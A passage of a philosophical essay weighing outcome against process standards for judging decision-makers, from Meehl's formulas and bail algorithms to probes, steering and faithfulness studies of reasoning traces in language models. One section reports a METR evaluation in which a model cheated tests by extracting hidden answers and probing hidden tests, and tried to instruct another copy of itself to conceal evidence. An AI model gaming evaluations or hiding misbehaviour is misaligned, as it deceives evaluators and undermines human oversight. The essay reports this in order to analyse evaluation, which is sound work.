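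Hilary Kornblith replies in *On Reflection* (2012) that Korsgaard gives reflection powers it lacks. When the officer steps back and judges that nervousness is a bad reason, that judgment also comes from psychological processes, which she has not reflected on or endorsed. If those processes can't produce a real reason without her endorsement, she must reflect again to endorse the first reflection, and so on. If they can, it is unclear why an unreflective response to the applicant's debts couldn't also be a response to a reason. Kornblith adds that reflection often fails as a check because people who examine their own thinking tend to approve of what they already believe.

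Korsgaard can answer that Kornblith is describing the officer from outside. While the officer is deciding, she can't treat her judgment as just another event in her brain and wait to see what it produces. She has to ask what she ought to do. This is true of anyone who is deliberating, but it doesn't show that creatures who never deliberate have no reasons.

Kornblith's reply also does not show that reflection adds nothing. In *Maybe it helps to be conscious, after all*, Baumeister, Vohs and Masicampo (2014) accept that unconscious processes partly produce conscious ones, but still think that consciousness helps. In their earlier review, Baumeister and colleagues had borrowed Alfred Mele's analogy of a fuse, which helps set off a bomb even though someone has to light it. The officer did not choose to notice her inclination to refuse the nervous applicant, and unconscious processes produced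 her judgment that the inclination was unfair. But she would have refused him if she had not noticed it.

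## Can a decision-maker be judged by outcomes alone?

A bank can assess its loan officer by waiting to see which borrowers repay, which is simpler than asking how she reflects on her inclinations. It can assess its scoring model the same way. This is an outcome standard, which judges a decision-maker by the results of its decisions. The conscious deliberation benchmark is a process standard, which judges a decision-maker by how it reaches its decisions. If outcomes were enough, whether a machine deliberates would not matter to the quality of its decisions. Even if they are not enough, a defender of the benchmark still has to show that conscious deliberation is what the results leave out.

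### Records and justifications

Moor's 1979 paper contains an early defence of judging machines mainly by their results. The weight Moor gave to a computer's record and to its justifications depended on how clear the standards were. Betting on horses has a clear standard, because a horse either wins or doesn't. Nobody minds if a bettor who regularly picks winners can't explain how, and good explanations don't make up for repeated losses. Under clear standards, justifications matter only when the record is missing or people have reason to distrust it.

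Other decisions, such as which career to pursue or what grade to give a student, are hard to classify as correct or incorrect. A colleague can still check a professor's reasons for each grade. Moor's example of a machine whose reasons could be checked was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for hospital patients with bacterial infections. It contained over 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion or an action. After asking about laboratory results, allergies and kidney function, it recommended a treatment and could show how it had reached that recommendation. A doctor could therefore check its advice without knowing how often its past advice had been right. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

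That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often experts accept each other's recommendations. Victor Yu and colleagues made the comparison in 1979, using ten patients with meningitis. Specialists rated treatment plans without knowing who or what had proposed them. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's plans and between 42.5% and 62.5% of the plans from each of five medical-school experts. Ten patients are too few to establish a ranking, but the study shows that blind ratings can produce a record even where experts disagree. However, this method makes expert opinion the measure of success.

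Moor thought that evidence from a program's internal operation was useful in practice, because a program that performs well in general may contain hidden bugs. He did not think it was essential in principle, because people infer that others are competent without looking inside their heads. Weizenbaum had objected that computers are outsiders to human affairs. Moor replied that Weizenbaum was confusing a lack of information with a lack of competence. A computer may be very good at choosing treatments for bacterial infections even though it never gets one.

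Moor did not want people to trust computers easily. A company might announce that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff when the program has only identified the 20% of staff with the least seniority. He thought people must keep asking what a computer is competent to do, how anyone has demonstrated that competence, and why a computer should make a particular decision instead of a human. But he also gave results a lot of weight. If computers drove cars far more safely than people, and accidents rose sharply whenever people overrode them, he saw a persuasive case for preventing overrides.

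His one exception was that computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values are, or which take priority. People judge other decisions by these goals, and because the goals are basic, people have no further goals by which to judge a change in them. For example, a computer that adopted the goal of promoting computers' welfare at human expense could have a perfect record when judged by that goal.

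Johnson (2025) argues in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that this exception is unworkable because values are intertwined with computer decision-making. The scoring model's 15% cut-off, for example, balances the bank's profit on repaid loans against its losses on defaults. This calculation gives no weight to the harm done to reliable applicants whom the bank wrongly refuses, even if nobody at the bank decided to ignore that harm. Moor could answer that the people who set the cut-off made this choice, not the model. But a record of defaults, however good, would not reveal the omission.

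### Statistical rules against experts

Where standards are clear, simple formulas have long performed well against experts. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a patient will recover. A clinician can weigh the facts about the person informally, or someone can put them into a fixed formula. Meehl found about twenty relevant studies, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the clinician.

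By the 1990s, many studies had compared formulas with expert judgment. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 of them in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and concluded that formulas almost always predict as well as experts or better. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis published in 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, they did about equally well.

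These comparisons count against the claim that machines decide worse because they do not deliberate. Grove and Meehl describe the informal method as contemplation, sometimes with discussion at a case conference, which is close to what the benchmark demands. A formula that only multiplied and added usually matched it or did better. But the formulas relied on people to choose which facts mattered and record them in a usable form, and each formula predicted one thing that someone could later check.

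Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, but a clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for the injury, so the clinician should ignore its prediction. But people may also overrule a formula without such a good reason. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges performed worse than an algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations. The rest did at least as well as the algorithm, so some judges may have known something useful that it lacked.

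Formulas don't always beat people. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave 400 online participants short descriptions of 50 real defendants each and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a risk-assessment program used by American courts. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) reports nearly identical results from a repeat of this experiment, but also reports that algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants weren't told after each answer whether they were right. Judges rarely get such prompt feedback, so the original experiment, which provided it, probably overstated the accuracy of human judgement.

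### Outcomes that nobody observes

Bail decisions also show why a decision-maker's record can be harder to interpret than it seems. A judge must decide whether to jail a defendant before trial, which depends on predicting what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to make this prediction and tested whether using it would have led to better decisions than the judges made.

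The records contained later crimes only for defendants whom judges had released, so they could not show what a jailed defendant would have done if the algorithm had freed him. The researchers could not simply assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with similar files, because the judge may have seen something in court that was not in the files. Banks likewise don't know whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid their loans.

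Kleinberg and colleagues worked around the problem by comparing judges who received similar cases but differed in leniency. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 20 of the 90 commit a crime. A stricter judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 15 of the 80 do. The researchers apply the algorithm to the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known, and count the 10 with the highest predicted risk as jailed. If 7 of those 10 committed crimes, the remaining 80 include 13 offenders, two fewer than the stricter judge's 80. The method relies on the two judges' cases being comparable, and it can only test jailing more defendants than the lenient judge did, not releasing more.

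In a simulation using past New York cases, the algorithm could either reduce crime by about a quarter without jailing more people or jail about 42% fewer people without increasing crime. These are upper estimates, and nobody tested the policy in court. Judges may also care about things the algorithm was not predicting, so whether its choices were better depends partly on what counts as a better decision.

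A randomised trial can avoid comparing unlike cases. Researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two ways of reading breast X-rays. For half the women, two radiologists read each X-ray, as usual. For the other half, an AI system first scored each X-ray for risk. Usually one radiologist then read the lower-risk images and two read the highest-risk ones, guided by the system's marks. In 2025 the researchers reported that the AI-supported procedure found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, while false alarms rose only slightly.

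Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. In 2026 they reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. This met their test for showing that the new procedure was no worse, but chance could explain the difference. The trial provides strong evidence about radiologists who use this AI system in this way, but much less about how the system would perform alone.

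### Good decisions with bad results

Luck can make even a fully visible outcome misleading. Suppose a bet costs 10 and pays 30 with probability 0.6. It gains 0.6 × 30 − 10 = 8 on average, so someone who can afford the stake should take it, even though it loses 40% of the time. A second, independent bet with the same stake and prize pays with probability 0.2 and loses 4 on average. If one person takes the first bet and another takes the second, there is an 8% chance (0.4 × 0.2) that the sensible bettor loses and the foolish one wins.

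A longer record reduces the problem. After ten of the good bets, the chance of being behind overall is about 5.5%. But many decisions differ less than these bets do. If 4% of one lender's loans default and 5% of another's do, a standard statistical test would need about 6,700 loans from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a loan officer might not approve that many in her career.

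People tend to judge a single decision partly by its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each, from −3 for inexcusable to 3 for clearly correct. In one case, a doctor chose heart surgery for a man of 55. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Students rated the decision at 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions.

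It is sometimes reasonable to judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey point out that an observer often doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, so a disaster is some evidence that the danger was visible in advance. A series of results also helps people estimate the odds. To rule out these explanations, the researchers told 40 people in a further experiment to assume that a fair roulette wheel determined the results of bets. In one example, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The ratings also depended on the result of a bet he didn't take. If he took the $200, people rated his choice 15.1 when the bet would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

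When Baron and Hershey asked eight of the original students whether results should affect their ratings, seven said no, but results had affected those seven students' ratings anyway. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people and found a larger effect. The difference in ratings between success and failure was 0.77 standard deviations in one comparison and 1.1 in the other, up from 0.21 and 0.53 in the original study. The change of design probably explains part of the increase. Each new participant saw only one version of the case, whereas some of the original students had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it.

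Judging the doctor fairly requires knowing the odds and what information he had. A bank could keep the same facts about its scoring model by saving each application with the probability the model calculated. It could then check whether about 10% of the borrowers given a 10% risk defaulted. One default among them would not make that prediction a mistake.

### How much a clean record proves

Some failures are too rare to appear in an ordinary record. Suppose each decision has the same probability *p* of going badly wrong, and one failure makes no other more or less likely. The chance that *n* decisions in a row all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level, set this chance to 5%:

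(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

Three hundred decisions without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 takes 30,000 decisions without a failure. A single failure in *n* decisions raises the limit from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. A 1% rate of serious mistakes may be tolerable in a program that recommends films, but it would not be in one that sets doses of a dangerous drug, so 300 patients dosed without a failure would be weak evidence that the program is safe enough.

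Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States then had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars had a lower death rate, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 100 cars driving day and night would need about twelve and a half years. If the developers changed the software in the meantime, they would have to argue that the earlier miles still counted.

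The formula also assumes that decisions are independent, but real ones often fail together. Ten thousand loans made while employment was rising are weak evidence of how lending decisions will turn out in a recession, when many borrowers lose their jobs at once. If fifty banks use the same model, their judgements aren't independent, because a mistake in one will probably occur in all of them. For some decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear missiles, there is no useful record at all, so nobody can test a system that makes them by counting how often it was right.

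Inspecting how a system makes decisions can sometimes establish what its record can't. The example scoring formula gives the ratio of debt to income a weight of 2.8. Because that weight is positive, a higher ratio always raises the calculated risk if everything else stays the same. This holds for every possible applicant, which no number of past applications could establish. Such guarantees are much harder to obtain for a large neural network, which has no single weight for debt, so the rule of three decisions for every unit of certainty is harder to avoid.

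### Right for the wrong reason

A system can also succeed by relying on something that happens to accompany the right answer. This is usually called shortcut learning, after *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. A shortcut works on the usual test cases and fails when conditions change.

In a 2018 study, John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia using chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so recognising where an image came from could greatly improve the network's predictions. On new images from the same two systems, the network gave a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than one without it 93% of the time. At a third hospital system, this fell to about 82%. They also showed that a network could identify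 the source of an image almost perfectly, although they could not prove how much the pneumonia detector relied on this.

A program that has made accurate predictions can still be dangerous to use, even if the patients stay the same. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) described an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One program learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true in the records because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. A hospital that used the rule to send these patients home would have denied them that care.

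The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the program's rules. The project's most accurate system was a neural network, but they decided against using it on patients. They could have corrected how it handled asthma, but they worried that it had learned other rules of the same kind that nobody could see.

A defender of the outcome standard can argue for testing systems under more varied conditions. Zech and colleagues discovered their network's weakness by testing it somewhere new. Kenton and colleagues' test for agency also works without examining a system's internals, by changing the effects of its actions and watching for a response. But someone has to choose which conditions to vary, and the important one is easy to miss without any idea of what the system relies on. No responsible hospital would directly test one consequence of the asthma rule, because that would mean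 withholding intensive care.

### Deciding what counts as a success

Outcomes can also be unclear, because the number of successes sometimes depends on how people score them. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time.

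The model often passed tasks by exploiting the test. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to score it. METR detected such cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The model's time horizon therefore depended on how METR scored those attempts.

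| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of these measurements robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR instead judged what the model could do from other test results, supplied by OpenAI, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It also noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

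Evaluators could not tell from the answers alone which attempts were legitimate, because a stolen answer may be identical to one the model worked out itself, so they had to look at how the model had obtained its answers. The same is true of people. A loan officer could keep defaults at zero for years by lending struggling borrowers the money for their next payment, and her record would look excellent until the bank checked where the payments came from.

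A clean record can also be ambiguous because it could reflect either good behaviour or successful concealment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, since this suggested that monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents that OpenAI shared, the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR thought that telling better behaviour from better concealment would require deep access to a company's internal systems. Here it relied partly on the model's written reasoning, though how well such text reveals a model's process is disputed.

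### Whether the process has to be conscious

Luck, rare failures, shortcuts and cheating are all good reasons to examine a decision-maker's process. This requires information about odds, inputs, rules and causes, which people can often get from a system that nobody believes to be conscious. MYCIN, for example, explained a recommendation by listing the rules that had produced it, so its explanation was highly faithful by design. The loan officer deliberates consciously, but her explanation may be a post-hoc rationalisation.

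The better argument for the benchmark starts from Meehl's broken-leg example. Someone who is aware of what she is weighing may notice that a case is unlike any she has seen, and stop before applying her usual rule. The scoring model will calculate a probability for any application whose boxes contain numbers, even if the applicant has written in the margin that he starts a prison sentence on Monday. A good record on ordinary applications would hide this weakness.

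But the weakness is that the information about prison cannot affect the decision. The bank could fix this by sending the officer every application that includes a handwritten note, or by adding a program that finds unusual cases and holds them back. It could test either arrangement by planting strange applications among the ordinary ones. If only conscious beings could reliably notice such cases, consciousness would be a useful sign of competence. That would be a discovery about what systems can do, and the evidence from bail judges suggests that people who feel sure they have found an exception are often wrong.

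Even a perfect record of outcomes would not settle some complaints. Suppose a bank can fund one more loan and tosses a coin to choose between two applicants with the same calculated risk. Its expected profit is the same whichever applicant wins. The loser might accept the coin toss as fair, or she might think the bank owed her a reason. A published rule giving priority to the earlier application would provide one, and the bank could apply it without anyone deliberating about her case.

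## Do machines that reason step by step deliberate?

Premise 2 of the popular argument, that machines do not consciously deliberate, is hardest to judge for language models that write a reasoning trace. For this writing to be conscious deliberation, it must help produce the decision, not just accompany one the model has already reached. The model must also have something like awareness of what it is weighing, at least in Block's sense of access consciousness. The first condition can hold without the second. In a spreadsheet, each cell's result feeds into the next, but nobody thinks the spreadsheet is aware of its figures.

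### Reading a choice before the reasoning starts

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in a series of layers before it picks each token (a word or word fragment). Researchers can save the activations at any moment, including just before the model writes the first token of its reasoning. They can then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict what the model will eventually do from those activations. A common kind of probe uses the same formula as the bank's scoring model, with activations in place of facts about the borrower. Researchers set the probe's weights using runs whose outcomes they know, then test it on new runs.

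Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes to study tool calls, such as a bank model's request for an applicant's credit record. They tested two downloadable models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks that mix requests needing a tool with requests that don't. They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random run with a tool call higher than a random run without one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

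Before the models wrote any reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Accuracy dropped soon after the reasoning began and returned almost to 1 by the end. The probes decoded the same choice at the start and at the end more than 80% of the time.

### Steering the choice

A probe shows only that activations predict a choice, so researchers use activation steering to test whether the activations also influence it. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations from before the reasoning across runs that led to a tool call, then subtracted the average across runs that did not. If a model had only two activations, for example, averages of (2, 5) and (1, 3) would give a difference of (1, 2). Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model runs should make a tool call more likely, and subtracting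 one should make it less likely.

At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. Each figure comes from 100 new cases. Steering of similar strength derived from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no choices, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effect.

In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when its only tool was a volume control. Without steering, the model's reasoning and reply both stated that it could not play music. With steering, its reasoning again stated that the tool only adjusted the volume, but then suggested that the user might want the song played through that tool, and the model set the volume to 100.

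Two other language models compared the steered and unsteered reasoning. In one set of 100 cases in which steering pushed Qwen3-4B towards a tool call, they gave matching classifications for 58 of the reversed choices. In 53 of these, the steered reasoning supported the call with invented facts, settings or user wishes. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. Steering away from a call more often produced long hesitation. When a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model treated the missing state name as a problem, wrote almost three times as much as it had without steering, and requested more details instead of searching.

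These invented reasons resemble the explanations that people in the choice blindness experiments gave for faces they had rejected. But those people explained a choice after making it, whereas the model wrote its reasons before the tool call, so the reasons may have helped cause the call. Steering reversed fewer choices when Qwen3-4B ran with its reasoning switched off. On one benchmark, the strongest steering towards a tool call reversed 62% of choices with reasoning and 29% without. The reasoning may have amplified the effect of steering, but the longer text also gave the steering more tokens to act on.

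Another weakness of the experiment is that the researchers calculated the push from activations recorded before the reasoning but applied it throughout, including while the model was writing the tool call. The results show that this direction in the activations affects tool calls, but not that the model's state before reasoning had already determined its decision.

### Answers that rarely change

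*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports similar early signs in five instruction-following models with no special training in reasoning. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Probes that read the activations just before the reasoning scored above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Steering again led models to invent premises. One model, steered towards accepting a false sentence, wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the models stated true premises but gave an answer that did not follow from them.

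The exception was a task about whether a conclusion follows from its premises, on which the probes scored only 0.69 to 0.88. Reasoning generally helped most on this task, raising the largest model's accuracy from 65% to 90%. Cox and colleagues infer that the models worked out these answers while writing. They also tried steering one model that does have special training in reasoning, but had little success changing its answers.

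Researchers can also study a model's reasoning without a probe, by stopping the model partway through and making it answer at once. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), Datta, Zhao and colleagues did this after every sentence of the trace. In Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of cases on average, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. The rate varied widely between tasks. If one also counts brief changes that soon reversed, the answer changed in about 2% of choices between tools, 41% of multiple-choice questions and 81% of numerical problems.

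Datta and colleagues describe the text after the last change as potentially redundant, and stopping early saved about 500 tokens for a 2% loss of accuracy. But reasoning that confirms an answer need not be a rationalisation. A loan officer who leans towards refusal may check the applicant's income, find nothing to change her mind and refuse. She would have refused without the check too, but only the check could have revealed a mistake. To show that the later reasoning did not affect the answer, researchers would have to change its content and find that the answer stayed the same.

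When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis, no more than 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations. When they replaced it with misleading reasoning, more than half of the answers changed in every model on a task about spotting anachronisms. The models seldom needed reasoning to answer those questions, but they often followed the reasoning they were given.

### Predicting a choice and making one

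A probe may predict a model's choice from its activations before the model has made that choice. Similarly, a colleague who sees five missed payments on a loan application can predict that the loan officer will refuse it, and will probably be right even if the officer has not opened the file. One of the tool benchmarks combines requests that a tool can fulfil with requests that no available tool suits. Activations that represent whether a tool fits the request would predict the model's choice very well, whether the model settles on that choice before or after reasoning. The dispute over Libet's readiness potential raised the same difficulty, since early brain activity can predict a movement without being the decision to move.

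Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a probe that seems to detect a model's decision may be detecting its next word. A reasoning trace that compares several candidates has to name them, and just before each name appears, the activations must contain whatever the model needs to write it.

They separated the two using puzzles with several possible answers. From runs that ended correctly, they took the activations just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for an uninformed guess. The second was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for an uninformed guess. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

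To test whether the probe was too weak to find the final answer, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal of the right answer to Qwen's activations. At a tenth of its full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy to 31.7%, so the probe would probably have detected a real signal of that kind and size. It might have missed a weaker signal, or one that the model encodes differently.

In an exploratory test, they also replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The model then named the second candidate next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they left the activations unchanged. The name the model was about to write was therefore a poor predictor of its final answer.

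Another model and task gave the opposite result. When Qwen3-8B answered general-knowledge and academic questions, a probe could read the final answer much more easily than the next option, even before the model had mentioned any option. The model, the task, the type of probe and the positions in the text all differed from the first experiment, so it is not yet clear which difference mattered. Task difficulty is a plausible explanation. Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance on the puzzles without reasoning and got 51% right with it, so there may have been no answer for the probe to read early on.

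Han and colleagues do not claim that models decide late. They tried to steer the models' answers, but the method failed a preliminary check, so they could not establish which of these signals, if either, controls the answer.

### Easy and hard questions

Most of this research consists of preprints or workshop papers on models with 1.5 to 30 billion adjustable weights, which are small by current standards. The main exception is *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, and GPT-OSS, with 120 billion. It compared three ways of finding the model's answer partway through its reasoning: a probe, a forced early answer, and a second language model used to check whether the trace had reached a conclusion.

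On a broad test that mostly required recall, the probe and the forced answers often matched the final answer from the beginning, well before the trace revealed it. When asked about the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the meaning and went through the four options three times. Throughout, the probe gave a probability of over 90% to the answer the model eventually chose. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

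On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. DeepSeek-R1's trace revealed the answer about as fast as its activations did. One of the harder questions in the recall test was about the programming language Python, and the probe first predicted an answer that was correct for an older version. When the model wrote in its reasoning that the question was about Python 3, both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

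Signs of reconsideration, such as going back on an earlier step, were also more common when the model was uncertain. They made up 4.5% of steps in less confident traces and 2% in those where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. However, the shifts in the activations did not consistently come before or after the changes of mind in the text, so it is unclear whether writing "wait" helps to change the answer or reports that it has already changed.

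*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) rates each step of a response by its value, roughly how likely the model is to succeed from there. The share of responses with a high value from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61% when the models' thinking mode was on. The paper concludes that thinking solves more problems before the response begins. But an early high value can also mean that the model will reliably work the answer out, just as an accountant who is almost certain to total a column correctly still has to add it up. The result therefore does not establish that even useful reasoning comes too late to affect the answer.

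A driving test gives clearer evidence that a reasoning trace can affect a decision. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a driving model the same camera images but replaced its reasoning with an incorrect version. Its navigation score, which combines the share of its choices that were right with the share of right choices it found, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. Models trained to choose an action first and explain it afterwards performed better, but their training also differed in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the order. Together, the results suggest that reasoning can control a decision without being the best way to reach it.

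### When reasoning makes answers worse

People became worse at judging jams and posters when they analysed their reasons. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six tasks that people perform worse when thinking or talking aloud. Models did significantly worse with step-by-step reasoning on three of them: recognising faces, learning categories with exceptions, and judging whether strings of letters followed a hidden set of rules. People often do better on the letter-string task by relying on an impression of similarity than by trying to state the rules. On the same task, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasoned before answering, scored about 36 percentage points lower than GPT-4o, which did not.

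On the other three tasks, reasoning had mixed effects. Liu and colleagues therefore found a useful way to look for problems, but not a general rule that what hurts people also hurts models. Models may have far more working memory than people, for example, so a task that overloads a person may not overload a model. Even when reasoning makes both do worse, the causes may differ.

In newer models, step-by-step reasoning also helps on some tasks and hurts on others. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that models trained to think were more accurate on four of six benchmarks, often because they recovered from mistakes, but did worse on a logic test that the paper classes as pattern matching. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker meant but hurt on some trick questions, where the model could abandon a correct first answer. In *To Think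 or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), longer reasoning about other people's beliefs was associated with more failures, and limiting its length helped. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), thinking lowered one model's accuracy on tasks involving individual letters and made almost no difference to another's.

Longer reasoning does not always do harm. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found little evidence that too much thinking significantly reduced the accuracy of Qwen3 models on its simple questions, although it made them slower. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that accuracy commonly rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. Part of that fall could be because models write more on questions that are hard for them, so experiments that switch reasoning on and off, or limit its length, are better evidence of its effect.

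If switching reasoning on makes a model give wrong answers that it would otherwise have got right, the reasoning trace affects the answer and is not merely a commentary on one already fixed. These failures are also a problem for anyone who uses deliberation as a benchmark for deciding well, because a model can move closer to that benchmark and decide worse.

### Does the trace mention what mattered?

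A trace can influence an answer and still omit other influences on that answer. Researchers call a trace faithful to the extent that it reflects the process that produced the answer. In a common test, they add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint.

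In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models mention the hints they use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases in which it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. The test shows that the traces often leave out a hint the model used, but not that every other step was useless. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* examined the steps in a very small model and found that, after a hint, most of them had no appreciable effect on the outcome.

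Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then asked again with the two swapped. Some models said yes both times, or no both times, and gave plausible arguments for each answer. This happened in 13% of the question pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. Such contradictions on natural questions may therefore be much rarer than omissions of hints, although a model can be unfaithful without contradicting itself.

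Traces are more informative when the model depends on them. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave models tasks that were too hard to complete without written reasoning, and the models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read the trace. In 2026, Harry Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour, but Yubo Li and colleagues reported that a model under pressure from a user may change its answer even though its reasoning still supports the original one.

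Boppana and colleagues suggest a reason for this mixture. Training mostly rewards models for correct answers. This discourages traces full of falsehoods, which would often lead to wrong answers, but it does not require the model to be brief or to reveal its conclusion as soon as it has one. If that is right, traces are likely to be mostly relevant but poor evidence of when the model reached its answer.

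### What information does a model have access to?

Once a model has written that an applicant's debts are high, it can use that sentence in further reasoning, report it and act on it. Taken literally, this meets Block's description of access consciousness, but it shows access only to the text. Conscious deliberation requires access to the considerations that actually move the decision, and these may exist only in the model's activations. If a hint changes the answer without appearing in the written reasoning, it controls the model's action, but its absence from the text doesn't settle whether the model could have reported it. A loan officer may also keep quiet about an accent that she knows influenced her.

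One influential account of access is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel, and a state becomes conscious when it enters a limited-capacity workspace that makes it available to all of them. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published research on a global workspace in language models.

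To show that a model has such a workspace, researchers would need to find a small set of internal states that many different processes use. Altering one of these states should change what the model reports, infers and does, but should not disrupt routine tasks such as producing grammatical sentences. This would be good evidence of access consciousness. It would establish experience only if sharing information in this way is enough for experience, as the theory claims, and philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about that.

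### Can models report their own states?

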